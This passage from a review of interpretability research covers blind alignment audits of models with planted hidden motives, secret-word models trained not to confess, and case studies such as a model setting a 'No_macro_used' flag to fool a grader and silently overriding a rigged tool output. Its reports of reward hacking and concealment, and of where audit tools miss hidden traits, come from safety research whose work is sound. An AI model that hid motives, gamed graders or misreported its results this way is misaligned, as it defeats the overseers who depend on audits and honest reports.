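They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost every wording Qwen was more accurate when given the descriptions than when given the document. This answers part of Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the descriptions conveyed a property of the author that Qwen usually failed to infer from the document itself. The verbalizer had no access to the document, so anything specific to it in the descriptions had to come from the activations.

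However, the verbalizer might have inferred the era from old-fashioned words encoded in an activation, in which case Qwen itself need not have a variable for the era. Qwen also received eight versions of each description, or 32 to 64 in all, which gave it more chances to find a clue. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the documents directly, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source. An auditor with access to a stronger model may learn more by having it read the text, unless the model under study has information that the stronger one lacks.

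Denamganaï argues that seeing the activations as well as the transcript can help a reader only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle. Most measurements of confabulation use questions that the transcript does settle, so they are good for counting errors but can't show the tool's main advantage.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, tests questions about what a model would do if the prompt were different. Its method, CHIVE, starts with an unexpected behaviour in a language model. An investigator proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, the model misstated the range of a function, and the edit renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

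Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. An item counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, which leaves out borderline cases. The false items are plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit promising enough to try. Bazzani and Mossing report that several tools that read activations, including NLAs, predicted the outcomes no better than a baseline with only the transcript.

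Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in a smaller test. They showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked, and used NLA descriptions to judge whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA raised the score much after the first 100 iterations. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An activation comes from one run on one prompt, and the effect of a different prompt depends partly on computations that didn't happen in that run. A description could therefore name the right variable without helping anyone predict the effect of changing it.

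Longer training affected the other scores unevenly. Detection of secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the run, and the score for bloggers' ages levelled off. The score for a book's era fell after the first 100 iterations, as the score for maths methods did. Bazzani and Mossing could see these differences because they had labels, but someone searching for an unknown variable would see only that the reconstruction was improving.

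## Blind audits of models with planted secrets

Labelled tests measure how well a tool recovers variables that the tester already knows. A blind audit comes closer to real discovery, because the people searching don't know what they are looking for. One team trains a model organism, a model with a deliberately hidden trait, and a separate group of auditors tries to find the trait. Their answer can still be scored, because the first team knows what it planted.

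Most planted traits are habits or motives of the model, whereas a forecasting model's hidden variable would be a property of the world. In both cases, the auditor first has to think of the right question.

### One motive behind dozens of habits

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive concerning reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game to test NLAs, describe how the target acquired this motive. Its pretraining text included fabricated documents about a paper, supposedly by a group at Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as an aversion to advising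 people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

To win, the auditor must discover that the model has learned that its habits exploit errors in reward models. Noticing a single habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, isn't enough. As with the blinking neurons in Othello-GPT, a long list of odd patterns becomes easy to explain once someone finds the variable they share.

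*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the game found the motive. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. According to Anthropic's announcement of NLAs, interpretability tools had helped by leading auditors back to that data. These successes show that auditors can find a secret when they can search the documents that state it, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could read the secret from activations alone.

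### Automated auditors

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few for comparing tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the people with a language-model agent that could question the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop pooled their findings. Both rates may be lower in other audits, since Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

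Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose data left out the fabricated documents. The successful SAE may have been little more than an indirect way to search those documents. An SAE may also fail to learn a concept that is rarely stated in its training data, or that the network has pieced together from many texts.

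Both problems would be worse outside the game. Someone who doesn't know the variable can't check whether the SAE's data contains it, and a forecasting model's most interesting variables may be ones that no document states.

### Reading the motive without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text, both at a layer just before the middle of the target model. They ran their auditing agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the original study. With an NLA and no access to the training data, agents found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These rates can't be fairly compared with the earlier agent's 13%, because that agent used a different auditor model and different software.

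In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but agents didn't find one for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

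NLAs mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. An auditor of a forecasting model might have no strange output to start from, but such output wasn't always necessary. In a separate test on nine prompts, the NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study even for general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?"

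Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, it might have supplied the Oxford study from knowledge in its own weights after a faint hint in the activation. This hardly matters for an audit, because the knowledge comes from the target either way, but it matters for identifying which variable was active during a particular response. The activations probably contributed, since the NLAs trained on a later layer missed the motive although they presumably started with the same knowledge. Earlier work with other tools also found a feature for reward-model bias near the middle of the network but not in later layers.

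Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fabricated documents, won more often than agents that could also search data from later training. Agents with the later data seemed to assume that the misbehaviour started there, and they spent most of their searches on it. Agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An NLA did not help these agents, but it raised the win rate of agents with access to all the data.

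Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules gave it too little. This change could favour tools that read activations, but it could equally have favoured the SAE, which still didn't reliably help.

### Secret words

The reward-model target was trained on documents that described its secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead trained 20 models from Gemma 2 9B that had to infer their secret. Each of these "taboo" models, named after a word-guessing game, learned from conversations in which an assistant gave hints about a word, such as "smile", to a user who never guessed it. The word itself appeared in neither the training data nor the prompts.

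They then compared ways of finding the word. Some needed only the model's text, including one that wrote the start of the model's reply ("My secret word is...") and let the model finish it. Others used activations. The logit lens applies the network's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into probabilities for the next token, to an earlier layer. These are the shares of models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts:

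| Method | Secret word found |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Asking with adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply, before the game | 15% |
| Starting the model's reply, after three turns | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

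The logit lens and SAE results came from layer 32, which Cywiński and colleagues chose because the secret words often appeared there. An auditor who didn't know the words would not have known which layer to read. The most successful method used the model's hints, though Cywiński and colleagues doubt it would work on a model concealing an objective.

The same group soon had reason to think that such models can make activation tools look more effective than they are. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they first trained taboo models only on examples related to the secret, which biased the activations toward the secret word. Methods that read activations therefore worked unrealistically well. In the final version, they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations.

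They also trained two other kinds of model to keep secrets. One gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The other followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. On ordinary prompts, tokens from the logit lens or features from an SAE helped the auditor in most cases. The same information from the original model, before this training, didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode.

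When the prompts asked for the secret directly, writing the start of the model's reply for it was more useful than activation methods, and worked more than 90% of the time for gender and for the encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it. The same problem could affect a search for any variable, since a network may represent the variable only for inputs that require it.

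In these tests the auditor also had less to discover than in the reward-model game. It knew, for example, that the model had learned the user's gender, and only had to choose between two answers. A list of tokens related to women is easy to interpret with that knowledge, but much harder if the secret could be anything.

### Describing the difference between two models

If a secret entered a model through fine-tuning, an auditor with a copy of the original model can subtract what the two have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran both models on the same prompt and gave an NLA the difference at a single position:

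d = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The NLA had learned to describe whole activations, not differences between them, so it was first tested on word arithmetic. For example, taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something like "queen". At the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where the NLA never mentioned the answer when given only the activation for the third word ("woman" here).

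They then described the differences for 20 taboo models based on each of four open models, and recovered the secret word for most of them. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to generate any text. The results for "book" and "song" are weaker evidence because the NLA also mentioned these words for models with other secrets, though "song" to a lesser extent.

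Activations before the user's prompt can't depend on its content, so the trace that fine-tuning left there was the same for every prompt, and the NLA could decode it. This helps in finding a secret word that never changes. But a forecasting model's estimate of whether a particular bank will fail must depend on the information about that bank in the prompt, so examining only the earlier activations would miss it.

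NLAs did worse when the trait was broader than a word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three models that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misbehave more generally. An agent used each method's output to infer what the fine-tuning had taught, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for the activation difference lens, which combines several ways of reading the activation difference and steering with it. An agent that could only question the two models scored 1.80, but it was limited to five prompts.

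The NLA's descriptions usually started with a genre or format label, such as "Blog-style article tone", with only a passing mention of the subject of the fine-tuning. Because the labels recurred in nearly every description, the agent treated them as the main finding. Recurrence may be a sign that a claim is true, but the most frequent claim isn't necessarily the one an auditor needs.

Further training can make an NLA better at naming planted secrets. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded it for naming the secrets of six taboo models and the answers to word-arithmetic problems, then tested it on seven other taboo models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The reward can be computed only when the secrets are already known,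 so this training might not help with other kinds of variable.

*Diff Mining* (2026) uses a simpler method, comparing the two models' outputs to see how fine-tuning changes the scores given to possible next tokens. On the reward-model target, the tokens that stood out included "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "chocolate", which match planted preferences, and "AI", which fits the preferences' common theme. These connections are easy to see with the list of 52 preferences, but a blind auditor would still have to get from "AI" to the idea of exploiting reward models. Like activation differences, the method requires a version of the model from before it acquired the secret.

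### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Results from one target or one kind of secret may not apply to others, so Sheshadri and colleagues created a benchmark of 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations about AI safety, writing only positive feedback for Anthropic researchers, or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on documents describing it and two on chat transcripts demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair was trained only on examples of evasive answers, while the other was also trained on confessions marked as bad, using a method called KTO.

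An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and won if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone it won 35.5% of the time. The best tools added a second language model that wrote many varied prompts for the target:

| What the agent could use besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
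| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The target finishes a reply begun for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the same three prompting techniques had success rates of only 34.5% to 35.0%, so they depended heavily on a second model to use them well.

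Tools that read or edit activations helped most on models trained on documents and evasive answers. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. The tools made little difference for models trained on transcripts and evasive answers. For KTO-trained models, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points if the behaviour came from documents and 3.8 points if it came from transcripts. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, while activation oracles were among the better tools in this group.

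Some clear successes are not visible in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and in eight with an SAE. The SAE's features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy, which it had rarely thought to do without them. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting methods.

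In other cases, a tool produced the right clue but the agent missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries from an automated testing tool described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one.

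Some tools also created false leads. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them.

The results from activations may have been weak partly because the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools all used activations from 50 general prompts, which might never have triggered a behaviour limited to special circumstances. The benchmark also didn't test NLAs.

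### How far planted traits resemble learned beliefs

The planted traits are recent and narrow, whereas a model that learns to forecast from ordinary data builds up its variables gradually, and no document needs to state them. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make models with planted traits easier to audit. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a network.

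In the benchmark, activation tools helped with models that had read descriptions of their behaviour, but not with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Demonstrations are probably closer to ordinary learning, although these transcripts were still written to teach a particular behaviour. The motive that NLAs uncovered in the reward-model game came partly from documents, so the NLAs' 12% to 15% success rate may not carry over to a belief that a model inferred for itself.

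Planted secrets may be harder to find than natural variables in one respect, because researchers train the models to conceal them. A forecasting model isn't trained to conceal its variables, which may go unreported only because nobody has asked the right question or because the model can't put them into words. Bazzani and Mossing's test on authors' ages, eras and native languages used unplanted information that the model couldn't put into words, but they had chosen those attributes in advance and already had the labels.

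Most of these games are also designed on the assumption that there is something to find. An auditor who always expects a secret may report one in a model that has none. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flagged 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49).

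Researchers also disagree about whether scores like these are the right goal. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) argued for using benchmarks to measure progress in auditing. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that great science develops new ways of describing the world, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones.

Ngo's objection is especially relevant to unanticipated variables. In AuditBench, finding a real quirk that Llama already had doesn't count as a success, because the grader checks only for the planted behaviour. A person first thought of each planted behaviour and described it in a sentence. Researchers can't plant a variable that nobody has conceived of, and a grader with an answer key couldn't credit an auditor for finding one.

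## Case studies that trace a behaviour back to an unexpected variable

Unlike audits of planted secrets, case studies start with something a model did that nobody planned, such as answering an English question in Russian, and work backward to its cause inside the network. Starting from a behaviour narrows the search, because a dictionary may contain millions of features, but only a few hundred are active at any position in a text, and fewer still affect the output. The investigator doesn't have to guess the variable in advance, but does have to notice the behaviour and recognise the variable behind it.

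### Removing a cue without labels for it

To find out whether a feature contributed to an output, researchers can change the feature and measure how the output responds. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain this with a model choosing between "is" and "are". Their measure of the output, m, is the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". They run the model on "The teacher", replace a feature's value a with its value a′ from a run on "The teachers", and calculate the indirect effect:

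IE = m(with a′) − m(with a)

Repeating this for every feature would take far too many runs, so they estimate the effect from the slope of m at a:

IE ≈ slope × (a′ − a)

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features. The estimate was too low for some early parts of the network, so most experiments combined slopes from ten points between a and a′. The features with the largest effects, and the links between them, form a sparse feature circuit.

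One case study examined a classifier that read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the classifier had learned to detect profession or gender. On balanced data, its answers matched gender far more often than profession.

To fix this, Marks and colleagues developed a method called SHIFT. It finds the features that most affect the classifier's output, and a person then looks at what each one responds to and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of what the person would remove. These are the results on balanced data, in percent, where 50 in the gender column means no relation to gender:

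| | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

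Human judgement did as well overall as a ranking based on gender labels, and better for the worst group, meaning whichever of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses the classifier got wrong most often. This is good evidence that someone can find an unintended cue by examining the features behind an output.

But gender is a familiar variable, and people can easily see that a pronoun shouldn't determine the predicted profession. In a model that forecasts bank failures, a feature that looks irrelevant might be a misleading cue or a real warning sign that nobody knew about, and a person using SHIFT would remove it in either case.

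*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts. The features of these SAEs accounted for some of the influence that an ordinary SAE had left in its reconstruction errors. Because the study chose which features to remove by their effect on gender accuracy rather than by human judgement, it tests the quality of the features but doesn't show whether anyone could have used them to discover gender.

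### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph traces the causes of one output on one prompt, including the intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first build a replacement model, in which sparse features from a cross-layer transcoder substitute for the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws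 on earlier ones, from the original model's run. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct effects between features linear. If feature s has activation a(s), and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to a later feature t, the total input to t is a simple sum:

h(t) = sum over s of a(s) × w(s→t)

Each term in this sum becomes an arrow in the graph. The arrows lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the output. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so influence that passes through them can't be traced further back.

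Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The researchers ignore the arrows' signs and scale them so that those entering each feature add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of shares, the influence of each feature on every other one, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose features for "say Austin" supply 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and a Texas feature supplies 50% of the input to those features. If the Texas feature also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. Pruning drops features with little influence on the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and errors while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

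The researchers then group related features by hand, because the dictionary often splits a concept across several features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completed with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods was good enough for every case.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues test the graph on the original model, since the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

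In a broader test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later. The case-study tests are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features, try several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect.

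### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the end of the line, where the word both rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before Claude had written any of the line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line by promoting features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

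The researchers also tried to replace the planned word with "green", using a feature from another poem. This changed the ending only when they made the edit at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

A linear probe could have found the planned word if someone had thought to look for it at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues expect that coming up with such hypotheses will often be the hardest part of interpretability, and that simpler tools may be enough to test them. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective because they didn't register their guesses beforehand or make a blind comparison.

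*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half the poems studied. In the others, either Claude didn't plan or the dictionary had no feature for the word. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts tried.

The NLA experiment that changed a planned "rabbit" to "mouse", successfully about half the time, repeated this case on Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same couplet and made the edit at the same line break. They added Δ, the difference between the activations rebuilt from the mouse and rabbit descriptions, to the original activation h:

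h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

At a strength α of 0.5 or above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, but some lines became incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the mouse description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku when the NLA read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning features.

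The two studies used different models and tools, and both found evidence of the same kind of plan. But the second was a replication, so its researchers already knew where to look and which word to expect. They also note that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made that word more likely anywhere.

### Two causes of similar habits

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs on the auditing-game model that had learned to exploit reward models. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add a rhyme about having written it. The graph traced this extra rhyme to features for reward-model bias, and suppressing those features reduced the rhyme's probability from about 48% to 12%.

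The same features contributed to the model's habit of recommending chocolate, but most of the influence on "chocolate" came directly from general recipe features. Training seems to have created a separate shortcut for this habit. An auditor who knew about the hidden motive might have assumed that it explained both habits equally well.

One of the bias features was active in all 100 short prompts that the researchers formatted as conversations, but in only one of them without that formatting. It would have been hard to find by comparing conversations with one another, because it was active in all of them. Tracing back from an output doesn't require examples that differ in whether the feature is active. However, this wasn't a blind search, because the researchers already knew the motive.

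### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic has since used NLAs to investigate unplanned behaviour in its own models before release. Investigators in such audits usually start with only vague ideas about the cause, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was the one it then answered in.

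In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka, but that does not seem to explain the Russian reply. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then checked five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

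Since the language appeared before any plausible clue, the researchers suspected an error in the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but not the answers, the model would have learned to guess the original language from subtle traces in the English. The researchers later found training examples like this.

This is the clearest of these cases for the discovery of an unanticipated world-state variable. The user's supposed native language is a property of the situation, nobody had been looking for it, and finding it led to a correct prediction about the training data. The exact variable is less certain, because the mistranslated examples would have rewarded the model for detecting text translated from Russian, whether or not it represented anything about the user. Counting mentions of "Russian" also can't distinguish a belief about the user from a plan to answer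 in Russian. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

### Why Claude ignored a tool

An automated audit of Opus 4.6 found that it sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its instructions were to report results accurately, but they also described tool outputs as hidden from the user, so deliberate deception was one possible explanation.

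The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

An attribution graph provides separate evidence for the first part of this account, that Claude had computed 491 in advance, because the graph uses SAE features rather than written descriptions. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem. When Claude wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

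The evidence against deception is weaker because it depends on when the word "deception" first appears in the NLA's descriptions. An NLA can omit something the activation contains, so the word's absence from earlier descriptions doesn't rule out a plan to deceive.

### Reasoning about an unseen grader

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. This looked like an attempt to mislead someone, but nothing the model had written explained it. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader that would score the work and characterized the variable as a way to fool the grader.

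Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting, using Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

The researchers then changed the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They converted this change into a steering vector and applied it to a single token at the end of the formula. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment because the edit changed a supposed belief about the reward and didn't contain the answer it was meant to produce.

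However, the share of even answers depended on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. It also used a different model and task from the macro case, so it supports the general idea that NLAs can detect unstated reasoning about rewards but doesn't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing in that case.

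The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes what seems to be the same episode and states as fact that the model reasoned internally about avoiding detection. This evidence doesn't support that much certainty. The paper also cites Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

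### Variables that leave no trace

All these investigations began with an output that someone had noticed, so they offer no starting point for finding a belief that hasn't yet changed any output. Suppose a forecasting model represents that a bank is hiding losses, but other evidence has already raised its forecast of failure to 99%. Removing the belief might hardly change the forecast, so tracing would attribute little of the forecast to it. The same belief might determine the forecast in a case where the other evidence was weaker.

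A variable can also affect an output by keeping other features inactive. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress these features. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can't explain an answer that depended on this suppression. Researchers found the suppression by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, a method that requires some idea of what to vary.

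The original graphs also don't explain attention. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, its graph traced the answer back to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Anthropic researchers have since extended the method to attention, but much about these computations remains unclear. A model that forecasts from long documents would probably rely on attention to find the relevant evidence.

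Tracing more outputs can help only if the method fails for different reasons each time. If each trace had an independent 25% chance of success, tracing ten outputs that depended on the same variable would give at least one satisfying account 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). But if the dictionary has no feature for that variable, all ten could fail. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be very likely to miss important computations, so finding nothing suspicious should only slightly increase confidence that a model is safe.

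They also call their published examples a biased sample, because they chose cases where the method had revealed something interesting. The same caution applies to the NLA investigations. Finding the mistranslated training data is strong evidence for one explanation of one behaviour, but it doesn't show how often an NLA's suggestions are right. Researchers would have to publish the unsuccessful leads too for readers to judge that.

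## Selecting the features that matter from millions

To find a variable that hasn't yet produced a strange output, a researcher has to search the whole dictionary, but the largest dictionaries are too long to read. Spending one minute on each of 12 million features would take one person 100 years, at eight hours a day and 250 days a year. Researchers therefore rank or filter the features and read a few hundred at most, so their choice of ranking or filter largely determines what they can find.

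### How large a dictionary has to be

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. On average, fewer than 300 were active at each token.

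Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them even in this dictionary. To see why, they compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for each one. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its name made up roughly one in N tokens. For the largest SAE, that is one in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

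This rule comes from concepts with distinctive one-word names. It may not hold for a variable like "this bank is hiding losses", which writers can express in many ways. Information can also be present without a feature of its own, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together pick out New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list of features.

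### Writing and scoring labels

Nearly every way of searching a dictionary depends on feature labels, which a language model usually writes from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Another model can then score a label in several ways. In a detection test, it reads texts, only some of which activate the feature, and picks the ones that fit the label. In a fuzzing test, it reads a text with some words highlighted and judges whether the label fits those words.

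A good label is specific, so the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive, so the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features with simple meanings by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for an irrelevant label to 3 for one that cleanly identified the text. Strong activations scored higher than weak ones. For a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, so gaps caused by feature absorption would be easy to miss.

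A label can also fit every example seen so far and still be wrong. One feature was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. These examples fit the label "typos", but the feature was inactive on the same typo in an English sentence. "Typos in code" was too narrow, because the feature was also active on division by zero and invalid function inputs. The team settled on "errors in code" only after designing tests that could rule out the other two labels.

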